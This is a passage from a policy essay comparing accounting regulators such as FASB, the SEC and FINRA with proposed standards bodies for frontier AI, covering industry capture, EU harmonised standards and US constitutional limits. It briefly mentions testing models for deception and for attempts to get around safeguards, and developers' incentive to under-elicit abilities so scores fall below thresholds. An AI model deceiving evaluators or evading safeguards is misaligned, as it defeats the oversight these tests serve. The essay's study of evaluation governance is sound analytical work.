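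Douglas Skinner, an accounting scholar, questioned whether companies had sought the rule to manipulate their accounts. His *Discussion of "The implications of unverifiable fair-value accounting"* (2008) offers "a more benign explanation", that companies had an honest reason to dislike the old charge because it assumed every acquisition lost value at a steady rate. Ramanna accepts that this may have motivated some of them, but replies that it doesn't explain why support rose with the scope for discretion. He also can't rule out that FASB offered the impairment test as a tactical concession to achieve its main aim of getting rid of pooling.

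Managers' later behaviour gives his interpretation some support. *Evidence on the use of unverifiable estimates in required goodwill impairment* (Ramanna and Watts, 2009) examined companies whose share prices suggested that their goodwill had lost value. FASB had predicted that managers would generally use their estimates to tell investors what they privately knew about future cash flows. The evidence did not confirm this and was consistent with some of the self-interested behaviour the researchers expected. This doesn't establish that the new rule was worse than pooling, which had hidden goodwill altogether.

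### Three weeks in 2009

During the financial crisis, banks objected to fair-value rules that made them report large losses on mortgage bonds that few people wanted to buy. On 12 March 2009, members of a House subcommittee told Robert Herz, chairman of the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), to change the rules quickly or see Congress do it. FASB published proposals five days later, allowed about two weeks for comments, and approved the changes on 2 April.

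One change concerned bonds that a bank did not intend to sell and probably would not have to. Suppose a bank paid $100 for a bond that now sells for $60, and it expects to lose $10 in missed payments. Under the old rule, a bank that judged the fall in value to be more than temporary had to deduct the full $40 from its profits. Under the new rule, it could deduct $10 and report the other $30 elsewhere in its accounts. FASB, which then had only five members, passed the change by a vote of three to two.

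Mahoney (2009), in *Testimony of Jeffrey P. Mahoney*, also presented investors' views at the hearing. He spoke for the Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large shareholders and supported independent standard setting. But the *Wall Street Journal* reported that 31 financial companies and trade groups spent $27.6 million on lobbying about this and other subjects in the first quarter of the year.

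The pressure clearly changed when FASB acted, but its effect on the content of the changes is less certain. In December 2008 the SEC had advised Congress not to suspend fair-value accounting, but it also recommended better guidance for inactive markets and a review of how companies report impaired investments. FASB acted with little time for consultation, but it might have adopted something similar a year later through its normal process.

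| Episode | FASB's outside income | Pressure from Congress | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock options, 1993–95 | Contributions and sales | A Senate vote and a bill to make the SEC approve every standard | FASB let companies use a footnote |
| Goodwill, 1999–2001 | Contributions and sales | Two hearings, a House bill and a letter from 13 senators | FASB abolished pooling but dropped the yearly charge |
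| Stock options, 2004 | Compulsory fee | The House passed a bill; the Senate did not vote | FASB required the expense |
| Fair value, 2009 | Compulsory fee | A hearing and a threat to legislate | FASB relaxed the rules within three weeks |

When a compulsory fee funded FASB, the board resisted pressure from Congress once and yielded once, so secure funding alone does not protect a board from legislators. In all four cases, Congress threatened the rule or the board's authority, which it could have done regardless of who funded the board. Four cases are too few to estimate the fee's effect, and the politics changed each time.

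### What would show capture

To show that industry captured a standard, an investigator has to link a company's request to a change that worked against the standard's public purpose, not just count the industry representatives involved.

The 1995 retreat on stock options, when FASB let companies disclose the estimated cost in a footnote instead of counting it as an expense, comes close to a fully documented case of capture. The proposed and final rules are public, companies stated what they wanted in letters, and the board explained why it gave in. The law was meant to inform investors, and a footnote informed them less clearly than an expense would have. This was weak rather than strong capture, since investors were probably still better off with a required estimate than if FASB had done nothing.

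The evidence on goodwill accounting is less conclusive because FASB won its main point and may have traded one rule for another. Nobody has published the comparison for the AI Act's standards. Corporate Europe Observatory's count shows who took part, and its interviews suggest what some companies wanted, but it had no final text to examine because its report came out before any of the requested standards had gone to public enquiry.

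Counting accepted comments can also mislead, because some comments only correct spelling or cross-references. Suppose developers file 200 comments on a draft evaluation standard and the committee accepts 120 (60%), while independent testers file 50 and it accepts 20 (40%). The committee seems to favour developers. If the accepted comments include 90 minor corrections from developers and five from testers, and all the rejected comments are substantive, the committee has accepted 30 of the developers' 110 substantive comments (27%) and 15 of the testers' 45 (33%).

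Even the corrected figures give every substantive comment equal weight. One of the developers' 30 comments might reduce the number of attempts at each task from ten to one, which alone could lower a model's score from about 89% to 20%, below a 25% limit. The other 29 might change nothing important. An investigator should therefore score several existing models under both the draft and the final text, and look for the comments that led to any large difference.

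Industry may have influenced the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. The second draft, from December 2024, included large-scale illegal discrimination among the risks that developers had to assess. The third, from March 2025, moved it to a list of risks for them to consider. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, model providers had workshops with the code's chairs that other participants could not attend. Providers therefore had an opportunity to seek the looser requirement, but that doesn't show who requested it. The chairs may have decided for themselves that discrimination fitted poorly in a code about the most capable models. Minutes of the workshops could help settle the question.

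Similar records exist for JTC 21, but outsiders can't read them. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman closed her inquiry into the Commission's supervision of the committee without finding maladministration. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she says that the Commission meaningfully reviews the substance of standards and is working to increase civil society's participation. She still encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more openness.

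Comparing drafts also misses any bias that company experts wrote into the first one. A standard setter could reduce this problem by publishing initial contributions with their authors' names, or by asking independent testers to write a competing first draft of the most important clauses.

### A small industry with few outside experts

These channels are stronger in frontier AI, where there are few developers and few outsiders who can test their models. In a committee of 20, only six people might know how to draw out a model's hacking abilities. If four of those six work for developers and no one else on the committee does, developers hold 20% of the seats but make up two-thirds of the people who can draft the clause on testing for those abilities. The useful measure of participation in an AI committee would be the share of people writing each part who are independent.

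Many independent evaluators also used to work for developers. Beth Barnes left OpenAI and later founded METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. Paul Christiano, another former OpenAI researcher, became head of safety at the US government's AI institute in 2024. Such moves bring rare knowledge to public-interest organisations, and neither example is evidence of favouritism towards a former employer. But evaluators may also hope to work for a developer later, which gives them a reason not to antagonise it.

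Allen and Ramanna's results suggest a risk that people trained in the same few laboratories may share ideas about which dangers matter and what counts as a good test. If they all learned to rely on automated benchmarks, they may write a standard that gives too little weight to trials with human users, even if they have no wish to help any company. Recruiting people from cybersecurity, medicine and aviation safety would bring in other habits, though they would need time to learn how the models work.

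Control over access to their models gives developers more direct power. An outside tester usually needs the developer's permission to examine an unreleased model or to run one with its safeguards off. A tester who argues for a strict clause in a standard may soon need that permission. Both sides know that the developer can choose a more agreeable tester next time, so it can exert pressure without making a threat. Giving qualified testers a legal right of access would weaken this power, as would requiring developers to explain any refusal in writing.

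The case of Epoch AI, a research group, shows that even people who want to be independent can become dependent on industry. OpenAI funded the group's FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, but Epoch AI disclosed the funding only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced a high score on the test. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI said that OpenAI had agreed not to train on them and that Epoch AI was preparing a separate set that OpenAI could not see. It admitted that it should have been more open with the mathematicians who wrote the problems, some of whom had not known about OpenAI's role. Nobody has shown that the arrangement raised the score, but outsiders had to rely on an agreement they could not check.

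AI companies and their investors can also afford to lobby legislators. In August 2025, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a network of political committees with more than $100 million in commitments. They do not always succeed. Several large technology companies supported a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove it.

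An AI standard setter would probably face pressure from industry soon after writing its first demanding rule. When the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) faced such pressure, it at least had pension funds and other large investors who understood accounting and wanted better figures. AI safety evaluations mainly protect the public, who may never hear that a committee has cut the number of attempts a test requires from ten to one. The independent testers who would notice are few, and many depend on developers for access.

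## How governments and courts oversee the standard setter

A regulator that recognizes a private standard setter needs some way to reject a standard it thinks is wrong. The SEC can replace a FASB standard with its own rule. The European Commission can decline to cite a European standard and, under narrow conditions, write technical rules itself. Courts care about these powers because without them a private committee would be making law with no one in government accountable for it.

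### The SEC and the oil and gas rule

The SEC rarely needs to overrule FASB, because it has milder ways to influence the board. The SEC reviews FASB's annual support fee. Its accounting staff comment on drafts, observe the meetings of FASB's Emerging Issues Task Force and ask the board to deal with problems they find in company filings. They also publish their own interpretations, called Staff Accounting Bulletins, which companies rarely ignore. The SEC could withdraw recognition, but that would be a poor response to one bad standard because it would leave thousands of companies unsure which rules to follow.

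The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also preserves the SEC's power to write accounting rules itself. The best-known use of that power came long before the Act. After the 1973 oil embargo, Congress wanted reliable figures on American energy, and in 1975 it told the SEC to make oil and gas producers use uniform accounting. Producers were using two methods. If a company drills ten wells at $10 million each and finds oil in two, under the "successful efforts" method it deducts the $80 million spent on dry wells from its profits at once. Under the "full cost" method, it treats the whole $100 million as the cost of finding the oil and deducts it gradually as it sells the oil. Many small explorers preferred full cost because a run of dry wells could otherwise wipe out their reported profits.

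In December 1977 FASB issued a standard that required the successful efforts method. Small producers protested that investors would stop funding them, and the Justice Department warned that the rule might reduce competition. The SEC held hearings, and in August 1978 it refused to impose the standard. It let companies keep using either method while it developed a third, which would record the value of oil and gas when a company found them. FASB suspended most of its standard the following February. The SEC abandoned its own method in 1981 because the estimates of underground reserves it depended on were too unreliable. American producers can still choose between the two older methods.

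The SEC's decision was defensible, since neither method measures how much oil a company has found. But the override gave one part of the industry what it wanted and left investors with accounts that were hard to compare, the problem Congress had asked the SEC to solve. The SEC also found it much easier to block a standard than to write a better one. An AI regulator could have the same difficulty if it rejected a hacking test as too expensive and then lacked the engineers to design another. A law could reduce this risk by keeping the board's standard in force until the regulator has a replacement ready.

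### Refusing a European standard

The Commission can refuse to cite a standard, or cite it with a restriction that removes the presumption of conformity from particular clauses. For example, it could cite a cybersecurity standard but exclude a weak clause on testing.

A member state or the European Parliament can also ask the Commission to act by filing a formal objection to a standard under Article 11 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012), the law that governs European standardisation. The objector has to explain in detail why the standard falls short of the legal requirements it is supposed to cover. The Commission then consults experts and decides whether to publish, restrict, keep or withdraw the citation. A consumer group or a rival company can't file an objection, so it has to persuade a government or the Parliament to file one.

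Germany objected to standards for wood flooring and sports surfaces, arguing that they lacked methods for measuring the dangerous substances such products can release. In 2017 the Commission kept both citations. Germany sued, and the EU's courts had rejected its challenges by the end of 2020. Manufacturers could use the standards throughout the dispute. An objection to a test for AI models might well take longer to resolve than the models stay in use.

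### When the Commission can write the rules itself

Common specifications are the Commission's substitute for a missing or unsuitable standard. Under Article 41 of the AI Act, in the text that legislators adopted in 2024, the Commission must first have asked for a harmonised standard. At least one of these conditions must then apply:

- None of the European standards organisations accepted the request.
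- They did not deliver the standards by the deadline.
- The standards do not deal adequately with fundamental rights.
- The standards do not comply with the request.

In addition, the Official Journal must not already cite a harmonised standard that covers the same requirements, and the Commission must not expect to cite one within a reasonable period.

The Commission must also tell a committee of member states that it thinks the conditions are met, and consult an advisory forum that includes industry, academia and civil society. National representatives then vote on the draft specifications by qualified majority. A company that follows the specifications gets the same presumption of conformity as with a harmonised standard, while a company that doesn't must justify its own solution as at least equivalent. If the Commission later cites a harmonised standard on the same subject, it must repeal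 the overlapping specifications.

JTC 21 missed its deadlines, which meets one of the four conditions. But the Commission could still expect to cite the standards fairly soon, so it would have had trouble meeting the last requirement, and it proposed postponing the law instead.

Article 41 also covers the duties of companies that provide general-purpose models, including the duty to evaluate the most capable ones. The Commission can't yet use the article for safety evaluations because it has never requested a standard on them. It would first have to make a request, then wait until the standards organisations refused it, missed the deadline or delivered an inadequate standard. The Commission could write public rules soonest if every organisation refused.

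The Commission has shown that it can write demanding technical rules. In 2022 it adopted common specifications for high-risk diagnostic tests, including HIV tests for donated blood. They set how many samples manufacturers must test and what share of the results must be right. Common specifications for AI models could similarly require ten attempts at each hacking task and set a limit of 25%. But HIV researchers can check a test against people whose infection they have confirmed by other means, and nobody has an equivalent check on a model's true hacking ability.

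Copyright is a further obstacle. Kommerskollegium's *Common Specifications*, a brief from Sweden's national trade board, notes that it is unclear whether the Commission could publish specifications free of charge if they borrowed from ISO or IEC texts. If it avoided those texts, European rules could diverge from international ones.

### The proposed new standardisation law

The Commission planned to revise Regulation 1025/2012 as part of a "European Product Act", along with the general framework for product laws and the rules on market inspections. *Another Roadmap for the Revision of the Standardization Regulation Takes Shape* (2026), from KAN, a German body that represents workplace safety interests in standardisation, gave the end of September 2026 as the target. The Commission published the standardisation proposal on 6 October, according to The Brussels Times. It is a separate regulation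 that would replace the 2012 one. Parliament and the Council still have to examine it, so the 2012 regulation applies for now.

The proposal would require standards organisations to publish a list of everyone who takes part in developing each standard, according to ΕΕΛΛΑΚ's *Αναθεώρηση του Κανονισμού Τυποποίησης 1025/2012* (2026), an analysis on a Greek open-technology site. Corporate Europe Observatory had to search LinkedIn to identify participants. The list would not reveal consultants' clients unless the final law required consultants to disclose them.

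The Commission could also send requests to organisations other than the three official European ones (CEN, CENELEC and the telecommunications body ETSI). For safety evaluations, it might choose a body with more experience of frontier models than JTC 21 has. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) adds that the proposal would create free public repositories of standards written under EU law and clarify when the Commission can use common specifications as a fallback.

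A separate package, Omnibus IV, complicates the last of these changes. The Commission proposed it in May 2025 to write common specifications into product laws systematically, since only some of those laws had included them, as KAN explains. ΕΕΛΛΑΚ notes that the package's procedure differs from the one in the October proposal. The title of the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) lists by number the seven regulations that the package's main text would amend, and the AI Act is not among them.

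Industry mostly wants common specifications to stay rare. BDI's *Omnibus IV Simplification Package Common Specifications* (2025), from the main German industry federation, accepts them in well-justified cases if the drafting is transparent and experts take part. The *Joint statement on the Commission's proposal on Common Specifications*, signed by several industry groups, is more critical, warning of "a parallel structure". Small-business organisations want common specifications only as a last resort, and are just as wary of requests to new standards organisations. But EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026) quotes one of their leaders welcoming the idea of citing technical specifications, which are less formal European documents, because small firms would get a presumption of conformity sooner.

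CEN and CENELEC had already called in *Shaping the Future* (2025) for faster citation. They support the aim of faster standards but say that parts of the October proposal could weaken the system it is meant to improve, according to Zazoom's *CEN e CENELEC intervengono sulla proposta della Commissione UE per la revisione* (2026). They have an interest in the outcome because the proposal would give them competitors. Companies do too, because they sit on the committees that write standards but would have no seat when officials write common specifications.

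*Towards the EU Product Act* (2026), by the European consumer federation BEUC, concentrates on unsafe goods from online marketplaces and on better enforcement. When the EU was drafting the AI Act, BEUC argued that standards should settle technical matters and leave fundamental rights to the law. ANEC, another consumer body, mainly wants a stronger voice in the standards committees. These aims can conflict, because giving consumer groups a bigger role in the committees makes it easier to defend leaving value judgements to those committees.

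### Private rule-writers under the US Constitution

The American case law began with a 1935 statute on the coal industry. Congress let the producers of more than two-thirds of the country's coal agree on maximum working hours with representatives of more than half the miners, and made those hours binding on every other producer that had accepted the industry's code. Producers that refused the code faced a heavy tax. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936) the Supreme Court struck this down, calling it "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because it gave some companies power over competitors whose interests might be opposed to theirs.

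Congress tried again in 1937 with a law that let boards of coal producers propose minimum prices, which a federal commission could approve, reject or change. The Court upheld the law in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940) because the producers were subordinate to the commission. Private bodies can therefore help regulate if a public authority keeps the final decision.

Judges have since had to decide how much control the public authority needs. In 2020 Congress let a private body write national safety and anti-doping rules for horse racing. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection and competition agency, had to approve any rule that was consistent with the statute, even if it disagreed with the policy. A federal appeals court held in 2022 that this gave the FTC too little control. Within weeks Congress gave the FTC power to change the rules itself. Appeals courts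 then accepted the private body's power to write rules but disagreed about its enforcement powers. In 2025 the Supreme Court told them to reconsider in light of its new decision on telephone subsidies.

An American copy of the EU's system might fail the 2022 test, because the European Commission can reject a European standard but can't rewrite it. The copy would be easier to defend if its standards were optional, as the EU's are.

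The telephone case, *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), is more encouraging for anyone who wants a fast standard setter. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) charges telecoms companies to subsidise phone and internet services. A private company estimates how much money the programme will need each quarter, and its estimate takes effect unless the FCC changes it within 14 days. The challengers argued that the company was really deciding the charge. The Supreme Court rejected this argument by six votes to three, because the company only advises the FCC, which can change the figure.

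An AI standard setter could use the same arrangement for an annex of test tasks, with each revision taking effect unless the regulator objected in time. The precedent may not apply to everything the body writes, because forecasting the cost of a subsidy programme involves much less policy judgment than deciding how dangerous a model is allowed to be. FASB's standards do involve policy and also take effect without a vote by the SEC, but the SEC can replace any of them.

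### Cato's objection to a body that can block releases

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that a private body's power is much harder to justify if it can keep a product off the market. FINRA can expel a stockbroking firm, which usually shuts the firm out of the industry. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court held at an early stage of the case that FINRA probably could not expel a firm through a fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the merits. An AI body that could stop a release might cost a developer billions of dollars, so Cato expects courts to demand at least as much supervision of that body as of FINRA.

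That supervision takes time, and speed was one of the main reasons for using a private body. Cato argues that "the constitutional cure threatens the underlying justification for this regulatory approach," citing the history of securities regulation. In the 1930s the SEC largely let the stock exchanges govern themselves and kept its powers in reserve. Congress expanded those powers in 1975, after experience exposed gaps in self-regulation, and the SEC now controls much of what the private bodies do. Cato would therefore leave research, standards, testing and audits to private bodies. A federal agency would either impose fines and bans on deployment itself or promptly review them before they took effect.

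FASB's history fits this argument fairly well. FASB has no power to punish, and after more than 50 years it still issues standards without prior approval, while FINRA has to submit most of its rule changes to the SEC. But accounting has also had fewer scandals over how the private body treats individual firms, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of enforcement powers.

The best reply to Cato is that a compulsory standard can also block a release. If a statute banned the release of any model that solves more than 25% of a set of hacking tasks, a private board could keep a model that scores 20% on one attempt off the market by requiring ten attempts at each task, which could raise its score above the limit. The enforcement agency would have nothing left to decide. The Supreme Court objected even to the role of the coal producers of 1935, who had no power to close a mine and only took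 part in writing rules about hours and wages.

Cato is right that a company facing a ban needs its own hearing, while a general standard can be open to argument from everyone before it takes effect. But moving enforcement to an agency doesn't remove the constitutional problem if the standard still decides the result. Moving enforcement helps more if the agency also sets the limit, or treats the score as evidence and decides each case itself. Cato partly accepts this, because it would leave capability thresholds and a minimum level of evaluation to CAISI, the government's AI centre.

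### What European courts require

Europe's equivalent of *Carter Coal* is *Meroni*, a 1958 Court of Justice case. The High Authority, a forerunner of the Commission, had let two private bodies in Brussels run a system of charges on steelmakers that evened out the price of scrap metal. Meroni, an Italian steel company, refused to pay, and the Court ruled in its favour. Under the *Meroni* doctrine, an EU institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers but not wide discretion over policy, and it must supervise how the other body uses those powers.

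Defenders of harmonised standards argue that the *Meroni* doctrine does not apply to them, or that the system satisfies it, because standards are voluntary and the Commission checks each one before citing it. Both arguments are weaker if companies have no practical alternative to the standard or if the check is superficial. They would be weakest for a standard that set an acceptable level of catastrophic risk, because that is about as broad a policy choice as a committee could make. *Meroni* is therefore another reason to let a committee define the test but have a public authority choose the acceptable level of risk.

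The Court went further in *James Elliott Construction* (C-613/14) in 2016. An Irish builder had bought crushed rock for a youth centre in Dublin, and a mineral in the rock swelled and cracked the building. The contract referred to an Irish standard based on a European one. Ireland's Supreme Court asked whether the Court of Justice could interpret the European standard even though a private body had written it. The Court said yes, because a harmonised standard that the Commission has cited forms part of EU law. It stressed that the Commission initiates, manages and monitors the drafting. It also held that the presumption of conformity did not bind a national court settling a contract dispute.

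If a company and a regulator disagree about what "an appropriate number of attempts" means in a cited AI standard, a national court can ask the Court of Justice to interpret the phrase. The Court's interpretation will apply throughout the EU, even if the committee that wrote the standard meant something else. The ruling did not settle whether the Court could also strike down a standard's content.

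*Positionspapier zum Umgang mit hEN* (2026), from the German electrical and digital industry association ZVEI, says that late or missing citations have become much more common and blames a change in the Commission's practice, which it calls a direct result of *James Elliott*. The Court did not order slower checks, but once a private text counts as EU law, the Commission has good reason to check it carefully before citing it, which partly explains the delay.

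A later case concerned a cigarette test that may have understated what smokers inhale. EU law caps the tar and nicotine that cigarettes may emit and refers to ISO standards for measuring them. Many filters have tiny holes that let in air and dilute the smoke. A Dutch anti-smoking foundation complained that the ISO method leaves these holes open, although smokers cover them with their fingers and lips and so inhale far more. In 2022 the Court of Justice held that the ISO standards could bind manufacturers, who could obtain them through their national standards bodies, but not the public, because the EU had never published them in the Official Journal.

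This is close to the elicitation problem in AI, where a gentle test reveals less danger than real use would. The case shows that outsiders can sometimes challenge a private test in court, though the foundation could do so partly because the standard was hard to get. The case is also a good reason for an AI standard setter to publish its test method, even if the tasks stay secret.

### The president's power after *Trump v. Slaughter*

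On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress cannot stop the president from dismissing members of the FTC without a reason such as neglect of duty. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed this protection. Before the ruling, Congress could hope to protect an AI standard setter from politics by putting it under an independent commission whose members were protected in this way.

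The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the majority held that the FTC uses executive power when it issues binding rules, decides cases and sues companies. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives this power to the president alone, who must therefore be able to dismiss anyone who uses it. The decision directly covers only the FTC, but the Congressional Research Service thinks similar protections against dismissal at dozens of agencies are now legally vulnerable. On the same day, the Court upheld the protection of the Federal Reserve's governors, citing the central bank's "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI commission would lack.

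Even before *Slaughter*, SEC commissioners had weaker legal protection from dismissal than FTC commissioners. The law that created the SEC never said that the president needs a reason to dismiss a commissioner, and courts had only assumed so. *Slaughter* does not let the president dismiss FASB's members, whom private trustees appoint. But a president who controls the SEC can influence how it reviews FASB's budget, what interpretations its staff issue, and whether it overrides a standard.

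Political control of the SEC had affected accounting before *Slaughter*. In March 2022, SEC staff issued a bulletin that told companies holding crypto-assets for customers to record a matching liability on their balance sheets. Banks and crypto companies objected. Congress voted to overturn the bulletin in 2024, but President Biden vetoed the resolution. SEC staff withdrew it in January 2025, three days after President Trump took office. The bulletin had many critics in both parties, so withdrawing it may have been good policy, but a change of administration was enough to reverse it.

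Under an American AI law, a regulator that can change any standard can correct one that developers have weakened. But a president who wants a model released quickly, or who dislikes its developer, can make the regulator change a sound standard. Taking away the regulator's power would prevent that interference, but then nobody could correct a board that developers control, and courts might strike down the whole arrangement under the coal cases.

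Procedural rules can ease the problem. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned general rules about how agencies must act, and that Congress could also require a quorum or a supermajority. An AI law could let the regulator change a standard only after publishing its proposal, taking comments and giving reasons that a court can review. A president could replace the commissioners in a day, but the new ones would still need months and some evidence to cut the number of attempts from ten to one. The same procedure would slow an honest regulator trying to repair a captured standard, so the law might allow a short emergency suspension with a fixed end date.

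If the regulator needs a quorum of three members to act, a president can stop it from acting by leaving seats empty, and standards that need its approval would then never take effect. To avoid this, standards could take effect automatically unless the regulator objects, a default the Supreme Court accepted in the telephone case. But the FCC could have stepped in during the 14 days before that default applied, while a regulator without a quorum could not. A developer challenging the standard would therefore argue that nobody in government was supervising the board.

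## Proposals for a single AI standards body in the United States

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that by July 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all wanted outsiders to test the most capable AI models before release, but disagreed about who should write the tests and who should be able to stop a release. Law professors, former officials and campaign groups published competing proposals for a standards body the same year. Some would have the body only write standards, while others would also let it test models and keep those that fail off the market.

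### Secret tests by a security agency

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026) on AI and cybersecurity. It gave agencies led by the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, 60 days to devise a classified test of how well AI models can hack, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose whether to ask for a decision, and whether to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it. The order states that these provisions do not authorize compulsory licensing. Because the test covers only hacking, a model that hacks poorly would not be covered even if it could help someone make a biological weapon.

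Test questions have to stay secret, but the order also allows the criteria to stay classified. A developer may not know in advance whether its next model will be covered, and outside researchers can't comment on the method. Wilson Sonsini (2026), another law firm, adds that the government will share results only "as appropriate" and has no deadline for replying. A developer therefore has little basis for contesting a decision.

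The Commerce Department's AI centre, CAISI, already led a voluntary testing programme with Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) points out that the order still gave the NSA's director the final say on which models to include.

Within weeks the government went well beyond voluntary testing, imposing export controls that led Anthropic to temporarily disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. OpenAI also made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, says both companies called the measures excessive. There was no published standard that either company could have met to avoid them. This helps explain why developers wanted a standards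 body, since written rules would also limit what officials could demand.

### Hassabis's standards body

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published the most influential of these designs on 14 July. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposes a federally overseen Standards Body modelled on FINRA, the private regulator of US stockbrokers. The body's funding would "likely mostly come from industry", and its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

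The Standards Body would choose benchmarks and set a threshold score. Any model that scored above it would be "Frontier-class", wherever it came from and whether or not its weights were public. Developers would submit these models for tests of hacking, biological threats, deception and attempts to get around safeguards, and the body would work with federal agencies and national laboratories on anything related to national security. It would update the tests perhaps every quarter. Developers would take part voluntarily at first. Once the process had been shown to work, a frontier model would have to pass the tests before anyone could deploy it in the US market.

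Hassabis does not say who would appoint the board, whether the independent experts would be a majority, or who would decide that the process had proved itself. That last decision would turn a voluntary review into a licence. If the board made it, companies could delay compulsory testing by keeping the board unconvinced. Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, asked for "a clear and precise roadmap" from the voluntary stage to the mandatory one.

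Under Hassabis's proposal, developers would help design the early tests, and the Standards Body would "eventually" build hidden tests of its own. Hassabis does not say that compulsory testing should wait for the hidden tests. If the law made testing compulsory before then, developers would be assessed with tests they had helped design. A statute could avoid this by delaying any pass mark until the body had enough hidden tasks for a full test.

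Kahn says the review would start at least 30 days before release, but Hassabis wrote "up to 30 days". Thirty days include about 21 working days, close to the 20 business days that are enough for most evaluations under the EU's code of practice. But if 30 days is the maximum, a developer could hand over a model a week before launch and still count as taking part.

A threshold based on scores also gives developers a reason to aim for scores just below it, or to make little effort to draw out a model's abilities. Hassabis hopes that the prestige of being a "Frontier Lab" will instead make developers want to reach the threshold. Prestige may have that effect while membership brings few duties, but less so once a failed test can stop a release.

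He also suggests that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers. Competitors that agreed to slow down on their own could face an antitrust case, so a private body would need legal protection or close government supervision before it organised a slowdown.

People who rarely agree praised the proposal. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful, and Microsoft's chief executive endorsed it. David Sacks, a former White House adviser who usually opposes regulation, preferred it to direct government control. But the technology analyst Carmi Levy called it a "self-serving roadmap". Support from the companies it would regulate doesn't show whether the plan is good, because they might like its weak points or prefer it to sudden export controls.

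### What FINRA does that FASB doesn't

FINRA writes rules for more than 3,000 brokerage firms, inspects the firms and punishes those that break the rules. If its examiners find that a broker traded constantly in a pensioner's account to earn commissions, FINRA's enforcement staff can bring a case before a panel, usually a FINRA hearing officer and two people with industry experience. The panel can fine the firm, suspend it or expel it. The firm can appeal to a council within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. The SEC also must approve most changes to FINRA's rules and can amend the rules itself.

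Brokerage firms elect some of the industry members of FINRA's board, but members from outside the industry must outnumber industry members. The Council on Foreign Relations article on designing an AI regulator mentions a lasting worry about "composition drift", in which the outside members gradually acquire conflicts of interest. A rule that only checks whether members are outsiders when they are appointed won't prevent this.

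FASB, by contrast, only writes rules. An AI body like FASB could require tests to give a model ten attempts at every hacking task, while one like FINRA would also run those tests and decide what happens to a developer whose model fails.

Having one body both write the rules and test models has advantages. Testers who discover that a task is broken can tell the rule-writers the same day, and a small body can share its few specialists between the two jobs. But the body would also have to judge its own work. If a model passed its test and then helped criminals break into a hospital's network, the body would have to find out whether the test was too easy, and it would have a strong incentive to blame the criminals' skill instead. By contrast, the SEC and investors can criticise a bad FASB rule without admitting a mistake of their own.

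FINRA's critics mostly complain about its enforcement. Kahn reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has accused it of favouring the firms that fund it, and that Brad Bennett, its former enforcement chief, thinks large firms sometimes find its fines cheaper than compliance. SLCG Economic Consulting found that FINRA labelled no firms as "restricted" in the first year after it gained the power to label high-risk firms that way, and thought at least 13 deserved the label. SLCG advises firms involved in securities lawsuits, and it based its count on its own reading of public records. These criticisms suggest that an AI body might write a demanding standard and then hesitate to apply it, though they don't show that FINRA's written rules are weak.

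That hesitation could be greater in AI. If FINRA expels one of its 3,000 firms, the customers can move to another broker. An AI body that blocked the newest model from one of five leading developers would face objections within hours from the developer's customers and investors, and probably from the White House.

*Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace...* (Steele, 2026) similarly concludes from the history of finance that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role under public oversight but can't replace that oversight.

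### The Treasury-backed plan

Three days after Hassabis published his essay, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing it, and the president had not yet seen it. The plan would let technology companies set safety standards with banks, which worry about AI-enabled hacking. It was unclear how the body would be funded and what tests it would use.

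Accounts differ on who would supervise the body. In July, Bloomberg's unnamed sources said it would report to the SEC. In September, Gadinis, the Berkeley law professor, wrote that it would report to a Treasury official. Both may have been right at the time, since the plan was still changing. The administration has published no text that settles the question.

The choice between the SEC and a Treasury official as supervisor would affect how much outsiders could see. The SEC publishes FINRA's proposed rules for comment and must give reasons when it rejects one. A Treasury official would have similar duties only if the law required them. The SEC knows how to supervise a private rule-writer but knows little about testing AI models.

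Either version would need an act of Congress to be binding. The SEC's power over private regulators covers bodies such as stock exchanges and associations of brokers, so it can't register an association of AI developers and require developers to join. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission also supervises a private regulator, for futures traders, but its powers don't cover AI either. Kahn overlooks this commission in writing that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit authority to oversee such bodies.

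According to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*, the administration circulated a draft executive order that called for a self-regulatory organization for companies with state-of-the-art models. By August 2026 the draft had stalled. An order could have helped organize a voluntary body, but it could not by itself have created a general power to make developers join or pay.

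### A board that writes and auditors who check

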